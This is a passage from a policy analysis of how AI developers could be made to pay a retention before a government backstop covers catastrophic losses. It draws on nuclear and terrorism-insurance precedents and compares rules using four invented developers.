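In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books, which was more than its revenue of $1.16 billion in the first half of that year. The settlement lets the company pay in instalments over about two years, and it did not noticeably slow the company's growth. CSIS reports that the money came from Anthropic's own balance sheet.

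The settlement is good evidence that a fast-growing developer can pay more than half a year's revenue if it has time and its investors remain confident. It is weaker evidence that a developer could pay for a catastrophe. The sum was 7.5% of the $20 billion in Trout's test, the company negotiated it in advance, and customers had little reason to stop using its models. After an attack on a power grid, a developer might owe far more while losing customers and investors.

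### Insurance and captives

Even a developer that can pay its retention may pass some of the loss to someone else. Suppose a developer has a $2.5 billion retention and runs a safety test that costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The test saves the developer an expected $2.5 million a year. If the developer insures $1 billion of the retention, the saving falls to $1.5 million, so it drops the test unless the insurer offers a discount for running it. At a premium of 8% of the policy limit, or $80 million a year, a 10% discount would save the developer $8 million a year, but only an insurer that could judge the test would offer one.

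Congress could forbid developers to insure part of the retention, for example by requiring them to bear at least $2 billion of any loss themselves. But victims would then depend on the developer's solvency for that $2 billion, and no insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer to limit that part of the loss. A ban would make little difference to the largest retentions at present. If insurers will sell only $500 million of catastrophe cover, a developer can insure only 2.5% of a $20 billion retention.

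A captive insurer is owned by the company it insures, so that company's shareholders may still bear the whole loss. CSIS therefore calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". But captives often buy reinsurance, which passes part of the loss to outsiders. A captive may also lack the money to honour its policy. If a captive with $200 million issued a $5 billion policy, and the law accepted that policy as full proof that the developer could pay, $4.8 billion of the retention might be unfunded.

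Trout objects that no outsider would judge a developer's risk if the developer used a captive. This objection is weaker for a retention, because the developer is supposed to bear that loss itself. The law could allow a captive to cover the retention if the captive held the full amount in safe securities and any reinsurance it bought were treated like ordinary insurance. The developer would lose the chance to invest that money in its business.

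### Contracts that move the loss to customers

OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount that customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and Anthropic offers comparable terms. OpenAI and several of its competitors make an exception for intellectual property claims, but not for cyberattacks or injuries.

In the earlier example, a faulty model cost 3,000 businesses $10 million each. If each had paid the developer $100,000 over the previous year, the developer would owe them $300 million out of a total loss of $30 billion. That is less than a $1 billion retention, so a backstop that covered only the developer's liabilities would pay nothing, and the businesses would bear the remaining $29.7 billion.

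People outside a contract can sue a developer despite the contract's liability cap, but the developer can ask its customers to cover those claims. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors online terms, says the terms for Anthropic's Claude.ai require users to pay the company's costs from certain claims, including claims over products they build with Claude. It found similar clauses on 84 platforms. A small business could cover little of the loss from a catastrophe, but a large bank might be able to repay a developer's entire retention.

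Congress could make both kinds of clause unenforceable for catastrophe losses within the retention. Developers would probably raise their prices or refuse some customers. Customers would also have less reason to be careful, and a utility that let a model operate its grid without safeguards should arguably bear part of the damage. An exception for customers' gross negligence would help, but the parties would then go to court over whether the customer had been grossly negligent.

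### Money from investors

CSIS reports that Anthropic has considered using investors' money to pay future settlements. The existing shareholders would usually still bear the loss. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion owes a $20 billion retention. The debt lowers the value of its existing shares to $180 billion. If new investors then buy $20 billion of shares at a fair price, they own 10% of a company worth $200 billion after it pays the retention. The existing shareholders' stake is still worth $180 billion, so they have borne the whole loss.

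Anthropic's founders might feel that loss less than its size suggests, because selling new shares would reduce their wealth but perhaps not their control. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of share will let them largely run the company indefinitely.

Investors would bear part of the loss if they had promised before the accident to buy the developer's shares at a fixed price. The law could treat such a promise as insurance and limit it in the same way. A binding promise would at least ensure that the money was available, though investors would charge a fee to commit it.

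### Subsidiaries and bankruptcy

A company can also limit its loss by putting the dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets. PitchBook (2026) describes Anthropic as a single corporate entity and contrasts it with OpenAI, which has several. If a separate company owed the damages for harm caused by an xAI model, victims could not automatically collect from SpaceX.

Nuclear power has the same arrangement. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that 11 limited liability companies owned 31 of the 103 reactors then operating in the United States. Three energy corporations were the parents of eight of these companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirmed in a letter to GAO that it applied the same insurance requirements to limited liability companies as to other reactor owners (NRC 2004).

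A parent guarantee would solve the problem more directly. The parent company would promise to pay whatever its subsidiary could not, and the promise would have to survive a later sale of the subsidiary. Under American nuclear law, a reactor owner can already rely on a parent's guarantee for the cost of dismantling old reactors if the parent meets certain financial requirements, according to NEI Magazine. For AI, guarantees might discourage large companies from buying or funding small laboratories, because a $1 billion investment could expose them to a $20 billion loss. A guarantee would also be worthless if the parent failed together with its subsidiary.

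If a developer goes bankrupt, victims may be paid only after lenders that hold collateral, and may have to share what remains with computing suppliers. Congress could give victims priority up to the amount of the retention. In the bankruptcy example above, priority for the first $20 billion would guarantee victims that sum however much the suppliers claimed. But suppliers and lenders would demand better terms. A 0.5% price increase on $441 billion of computing contracts would cost the developer an extra $2.2 billion over the life of those contracts.

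Collateral, meaning money or securities set aside in advance, would avoid the dispute if the law barred other creditors from claiming it. It is the safest of these remedies for victims and often the most expensive for developers.

### How reactor owners prove they can pay

Nuclear law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. The industry layer consists of deferred premiums, which reactor owners pay only after a large accident. NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* requires each owner to show, when it receives its licence and every year afterwards, that it could pay. The owner can choose among several kinds of proof:

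- a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay if the owner does not
- a letter of credit from a bank
- a revolving credit or loan agreement
- government securities held in escrow
- a certified financial statement showing enough cash flow, cash reserves or both
- another guarantee that the NRC approves

Cash flow means the cash left after operating costs, taxes, interest and dividends, and the owner must be able to produce it within three months.

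If an owner still fails to pay, the NRC pays the missing premium and the owner must reimburse it, according to FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*. Victims therefore do not have to wait while the government pursues the owner, but taxpayers bear the risk that the owner never pays.

The law also limits payments to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the whole industry would supply at most about $2.3 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service warns that this limit could slow payments to the public.

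The NRC has repeatedly studied how much reactor owners can afford, using a method that Professor Melicher of the University of Colorado developed in 1976. The latest analysis, by Arceneaux and colleagues, estimates that owners can afford a yearly charge of at most $20 million to $50 million, depending on the owner. Above $50 million, small owners and those with several reactors might not be able to pay. The present charge is near the bottom of that range.

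The Price-Anderson Act gives nuclear plant owners even more freedom in how they cover the primary layer. They may use private insurance, self-insurance, contractual promises from others or other proof of financial responsibility (text on OpenJurist). Arceneaux and colleagues report that, in practice, owners have always bought insurance.

### Proof from a company with few physical assets

An AI developer with few physical assets could still provide some of the listed kinds of proof. None of them requires a reactor's owner to pledge the reactor, which would be hard to sell after an accident anyway. Anthropic could put government securities in escrow even though it rents most of its computing power. But a bank might demand cash as security for a letter of credit if the developer owned little else that the bank could sell.

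The cash-flow option would suit AI badly. Most reactor owners paying deferred premiums would not have caused the accident and could keep selling electricity. An AI developer would owe its retention because its own model had caused the harm, so its customers might leave within weeks and the cash flow in its last financial statement might disappear. Annual statements would also be too infrequent for companies whose revenue can multiply within a year.

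Escrow is more reliable, but full escrow would be expensive. Suppose the escrowed money earns 4% a year in government securities and the developer's investors expect 12%. Each $1 billion in escrow then costs the developer $80 million a year in lost returns. A $20 billion deposit would cost $1.6 billion a year, more than five times as much as the $300 million safety programme. Anthropic could afford that, but a startup that had raised $5 billion could not make the deposit.

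A cheaper rule would require a developer with a $20 billion retention to put $2 billion in escrow and keep another $18 billion in liquid funds. The escrow would cost $160 million a year. A company like Anthropic already holds more than $18 billion in liquid funds, so keeping that amount would cost it little until its cash ran low. The regulator would need to check the funds every quarter and exclude any that the developer had pledged to a lender. Victims could still lose part of the $18 billion if the developer spent it between checks, so a parent guarantee or priority in bankruptcy would still be useful.

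A developer like Mistral could not meet this rule. The regulator could accept a smaller retention, but then either the backstop would start paying at a lower level of loss or victims would bear the difference. Or the regulator could bar the developer from releasing its most dangerous models until an investor or a larger company guaranteed the full amount. For a model that anyone can download, the guarantee would have to last long after the release, because the developer might close while people were still using copies.

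## The rules compared on the same developers

A retention that Anthropic could pay from its cash might put a company like Mistral out of business. The four invented developers below show how differently the main rules treat large and small firms. B, C and D earn all their revenue from AI.

| Invented developer | Yearly revenue | Market value | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a conglomerate | $400 billion, including $40 billion from AI | $3 trillion | 10^27 operations |
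| B, a specialist AI company | $50 billion | $900 billion | 10^27 operations |
| C, a startup | $200 million | $30 billion | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| D, a laboratory that lets anyone download its models | $50 million | $5 billion | 10^26 operations |

The next table gives each developer's retention. The $500 million matches the primary layer for nuclear power, and the 20% matches the terrorism programme's deductible rate. The other two rates are invented.

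| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million flat | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 20% of group revenue | $80 billion | $10 billion | $40 million | $10 million |
| 20% of AI revenue | $8 billion | $10 billion | $40 million | $10 million |
| 1% of market value | $30 billion | $9 billion | $300 million | $50 million |
| $1 billion per 10^26 operations | $10 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

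B owes $9 billion or $10 billion under every scaled rule, so it would have little reason to care which one Congress chose. The choice would matter a great deal to the other developers, because the amounts they owe vary widely. A owes $80 billion if the law counts all its revenue but $8 billion if it counts only AI revenue. The lower figure is less than B owes, although A is worth more than three times as much. C owes $40 million by revenue and $2 billion by compute. For D, the amounts under those two rules differ by a factor of 100.

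The flat sum is 10% of D's market value and less than 0.02% of A's. The compute rule burdens D even more, at 20% of its value, compared with 0.3% of A's.

Suppose each of the four developers in turn causes a $30 billion loss and can pay its retention. Of the $120 billion total, they would pay about $40 billion under the group revenue rule, $39 billion under market value, $23 billion under compute, $18 billion under AI revenue and $2 billion under the flat sum. C and D together account for only $50 million of the group revenue total, compared with $3 billion of the compute total.

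The rules also differ in which precautions they make worthwhile. As in the earlier examples, suppose each developer has a 1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of damage. No developer would buy the $2 million yearly test under the flat rule, because the test breaks even at a retention of $2 billion. A and B would buy it under any of the scaled rules. C would just break even under the compute rule, and D would not buy it under any rule. The $300 million safety programme, which breaks even at a retention of $60 billion, would be worthwhile only for A, and only if the law counted the whole group's revenue.

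### Floors, ceilings and combined rules

Congress could correct some of these results by adding a minimum or a maximum, or by combining two rules.

| Combined rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of group revenue, but at least $500 million | $80 billion | $10 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| 20% of group revenue, but at most $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $40 million | $10 million |
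| 20% of group revenue or the compute amount, whichever is greater | $80 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| The compute amount, but at most 5% of market value | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $250 million |

The $500 million floor would probably shut D out. It equals ten years of D's revenue, and the specialist AI policies that CSIS describes would cover at most a tenth of it. If insurers sold $500 million of catastrophe cover at 8% of the limit a year, the $40 million premium would take 80% of D's revenue and 20% of C's. B could easily pay that, and C could perhaps pay it with investors' money.

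Shutting D out may be right if its model could help someone make a biological weapon, since nobody can recall the copies. But the floor would also shut D out if its model could only translate recipes. A floor that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would avoid this. Lowering the floor to $50 million would also let D stay in business, but the public would then start paying after only the first $50 million of losses from a catastrophe.

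A ceiling excludes no developer, and among these four it helps only A. At a 1% annual risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, the $20 billion ceiling would save A an expected $600 million a year and cost taxpayers the same. A would still buy the $2 million test but would no longer pay for the safety programme. But the ceiling would also reduce A's incentive to move its laboratory into a separate company to escape the $80 billion retention.

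Setting retention at the greater of the revenue and compute amounts fixes the startup problem, because C can no longer train a powerful model with almost no retention. It also raises D's retention to a fifth of the company's value, so D would need a rich guarantor or have to stop releasing models of that size. Capping the compute amount at 5% of market value would make the retention manageable for D, but it would also lower C's to $1.5 billion, slightly too little for the $2 million test to pay for itself. Any rule that helps small firms enter the market will weaken the incentives of some firms that could have paid more.

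A law can also use two measures to decide which developers it covers. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply safety duties to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A and B meet both parts of this test. C and D easily pass the compute part, but their revenue is too low, so the law would cover them only if they spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Including spending is useful because it can cover a well-funded startup before it has sold anything.

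A backstop law that borrowed this test would have to say what an exempt developer is exempt from. If D were exempt from the retention but still covered by the backstop, the government would pay from the first dollar. If D were exempt from the whole scheme, it would have to pay the whole loss itself until its assets ran out, and victims would get no public money.

### What counts as one event

The retention can apply to each event or to each year. Suppose unrelated faults in two of B's models each cause $8 billion of damage in the same year. With a $10 billion retention per event, B pays the full $16 billion. With a $10 billion retention per year, B pays $10 billion and the government pays $6 billion. The yearly retention caps what B pays in a year, but once B has paid $10 billion, it has no financial reason to prevent another accident that year.

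How much B pays also depends on how the law defines a year. If one fault causes $6 billion of damage in December and another $6 billion in January, B pays all $12 billion under a calendar-year retention, but $10 billion if the law adds up losses over any 12 months.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, uses a 12-month period of this kind. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. The deaths can come from a single event or from everything one developer's models do over 12 months.

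Adding up unrelated harms makes sense in a liability law, since 100 separate deaths are as bad as 100 at once. In a backstop, it could make the Treasury pay for routine complaints. Suppose C has a yearly retention of $40 million, and by June its customers have won that much in claims over improper refunds and leaked data. Without a trigger, the government would then pay every further claim for the rest of the year. The backstop law should therefore add losses together only if they share a cause.

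But defining a shared cause is hard, especially for a model that anyone can download. Suppose that over three years, 20 criminal groups use D's model in separate attacks that do $1 billion of damage each, and D has a $1 billion retention. If the law treats the release of the model as the event, D owes $1 billion and the government pays $19 billion. If it treats each attack as an event, D owes $20 billion, four times what the company is worth, and most victims get nothing. The first definition gets victims paid, but after the first attack it leaves D with no financial reason to help prevent the next 19.

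Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of the release. A backstop could use the same period, though people might still be running copies of the model after it ends.

An attack may also involve more than one developer. If criminals plan a $30 billion attack with B's model and write the malware with D's, the law could require both developers to pay their retentions under the compute rule, $11 billion in total, or require only the larger retention. The model bill would let victims collect everything from either developer, which could then seek a contribution from the other. In practice, victims would collect from B. If a backstop law didn't specify which retentions apply, $1 billion would be in dispute between D and the taxpayer.

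### Merck and the meaning of "hostile"

Merck's dispute with its insurers over the NotPetya attack shows how much delay an undefined term can cause. The malware entered the company's network in June 2017 through Ukrainian accounting software. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2023).

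Merck had $1.75 billion of property cover above a $150 million deductible. The amounts were clear, but the parties disagreed about whether the policies covered the attack. The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very probably launched the attack. The insurers argued that "hostile" applied to any government act that showed ill will.

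The appeals court disagreed. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to malware spread through a commercial accounting program. But it refused to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would apply to, so the next company to suffer one could not be sure its insurer would pay.

More than 30 insurers were involved at the start, and the eight that remained were disputing about $700 million. New Jersey's highest court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the insurers reached a confidential settlement before it ruled, as Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports. The settlement came six and a half years after the attack. Meanwhile, the insurance industry rewrote its exclusions to address cyberattacks explicitly.

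Merck could afford to wait, and courts resolve doubts about an insurance exclusion in the customer's favour. Victims of an AI catastrophe might lack that legal advantage, because courts don't have to read a backstop statute the same way. If Congress covered losses from AI systems "escaping control" without defining the phrase, a court might have to decide whether a model had escaped or had followed a customer's careless instructions. A retention of $1 billion or $10 billion would do little for victims while that case went on.

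The terrorism programme avoids such lawsuits because, under the Treasury Department's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) rules, no court can review the Treasury Secretary's decision whether to certify an attack. This could be much faster than litigation. However, the government would be deciding whether it owes money, and after a $100 billion AI catastrophe it would have a strong reason to refuse. Congress could define the covered events in the statute, set a deadline for certification, and let courts review only whether the official had applied the definition.

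### The trigger and the $1 billion threshold

Recent AI bills contain loss thresholds that are easy to mistake for a retention. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control.

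These numbers limit when officials may act, but they do not make Anthropic pay the first $1 billion of a loss or the government pay the rest. They also apply to predicted damage, whereas a retention applies to damage that has already happened.

Even when a risk passed the threshold, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block the model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department and consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Critics objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model on sale. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after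 a safety backlash*.

Bills with opposite purposes use the same $1 billion threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that all the current American bills it compares define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion of damage. In the Future of Life Institute's bill, strict liability begins at about that level. An Illinois bill, which OpenAI supports and Anthropic opposes, would instead free developers from liability for property damage above $1 billion or for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people (Fortune 2026). The threshold's wide use shows that legislators consider it a reasonable definition of a catastrophe, but it is not evidence of how much a developer should pay.

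A backstop could use $1 billion as its trigger, much as the terrorism programme uses $200 million of industry losses. This would change nothing for B, which has a $10 billion retention and so pays for any loss near $1 billion anyway. But it would give C, which has a $40 million retention under the revenue rule, an incentive to let damage grow past the trigger. If C caused $990 million of damage, the backstop would not apply and C would owe all of it. If the damage grew to $1.01 billion, C would owe only $40 million, which is $950 million less.

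Congress can remove this cliff by having the government pay only the part of a loss above the trigger. C would then owe the first $1 billion, so the trigger would in effect replace its $40 million retention. Or Congress can set the trigger no higher than the smallest retention, which keeps small claims away from the Treasury without letting a developer owe less because a disaster was larger.

Casualty thresholds are hard to match to a dollar retention because a death has no fixed dollar value. Fifty-one deaths would meet a trigger of more than 50, but at the $3 million that the FAA counts for each casualty, they come to $153 million. That is well below a $500 million retention, so the government would pay nothing. A trigger limited to the three causes in Anthropic's draft would also be narrow. It would exclude the faulty model in the earlier example, which cost 3,000 businesses $30 billion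 in total.

### Which company, and on what date

A law that counts group revenue must define the group. The terrorism programme combines insurers under common control. Under its rules, one insurer controls another if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most of the directors. The Treasury can also find control below 25%. For example, it presumes control when an insurer has provided at least a quarter of another's capital and is one of that company's two largest shareholders, though the insurer can challenge the presumption.

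Such presumptions would be important for AI, because large technology companies often give startups both money and computing power. But under a simple 25% rule, if A bought 30% of C and the law then counted A's revenue, C's retention would jump from $40 million to about $80 billion. A would probably buy only 24%, or not invest at all. Counting only AI revenue would reduce C's retention to about $8 billion. The terrorism programme similarly combines only companies that are themselves insurers.

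The Future of Life Institute's bill uses a narrower test. It covers a parent company only if the parent has day-to-day managerial authority over developing, training, testing or releasing models, and it excludes passive investors. This would protect ordinary shareholders and lenders, but it might also let A own all of C, leave day-to-day decisions to C's managers and keep the $40 million retention.

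Companies can also change owners. In a letter about the terrorism programme, the Treasury Department (2003) considered an insurer that had left a larger group. If the separation was real, the insurer's deductible would depend only on its own premium from the previous year, even though it belonged to the group that year. The Treasury said it would probably look at who controlled the insurer on the day of the attack, and would check that the owners had not arranged the sale solely to get around the law. Its later rule, *Determination of affiliations* (2016), determines an insurer's affiliates as of the date of the act that triggers the programme.

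That date works for terrorism because an insurer cannot foresee an attack, but an AI developer might foresee a catastrophe. If A's tests revealed a serious danger in May, A could sell its laboratory in June, and its retention for a catastrophe in July would be $8 billion instead of $80 billion. Proving that A had sold the laboratory for this reason could take years.

Using the date of the model's release would fix this problem but create another. Suppose D releases a model, A buys D two years later, and the model then causes a catastrophe. D's retention on the release date was $10 million, but its new owner could pay thousands of times as much. The law could use whichever date gives the higher retention, but A might then refuse to buy D, even if A would have managed D's models more safely.

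New firms need their own rule because they have no previous year to measure. The Treasury Department's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* rules make an exception for new insurers. For an AI startup, the compute amount could apply until the firm has a full year of accounts.

### Keeping the numbers up to date

At 3% inflation, a flat $500 million would be worth about $277 million in today's money after 20 years. A percentage of revenue grows with the company, but the floors, ceilings and triggers around it do not. If B's revenue tripled to $150 billion, 20% would be $30 billion, but the ceiling would keep B's retention at $20 billion however much more it grew.

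Anthropic's framework adjusts its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. This is better than no adjustment, but a 3% increase matters little when a developer's sales triple in a year. If consumer prices set the adjustments, the threshold would soon cover many more developers than Congress intended, and a ceiling on developers' losses would soon protect companies that could pay far more.

The terrorism programme has used both fixed increases and a formula to set the industry-wide amount that determines how much federal money the Treasury must recover after an attack. Congress first set the amount to rise by $2 billion a year, from $29.5 billion in 2015 to $37.5 billion in 2019. Since 2020, the Treasury has calculated it each year as 20% of the industry's average premium over the previous three years. The formula updates the amount without a new vote, and insurers know the figure before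 the year begins.

A three-year average would adjust too slowly for AI. If B's revenue had tripled in each of the past two years to reach $50 billion, the average would be about $24 billion, and B's retention would be $4.8 billion instead of $10 billion. Congress could keep the automatic formula but use only the latest year. It could, for example, set the ceiling at 22% of all frontier developers' AI revenue. For these four developers, the ceiling would be about $20 billion, and it would double if the industry's revenue doubled.
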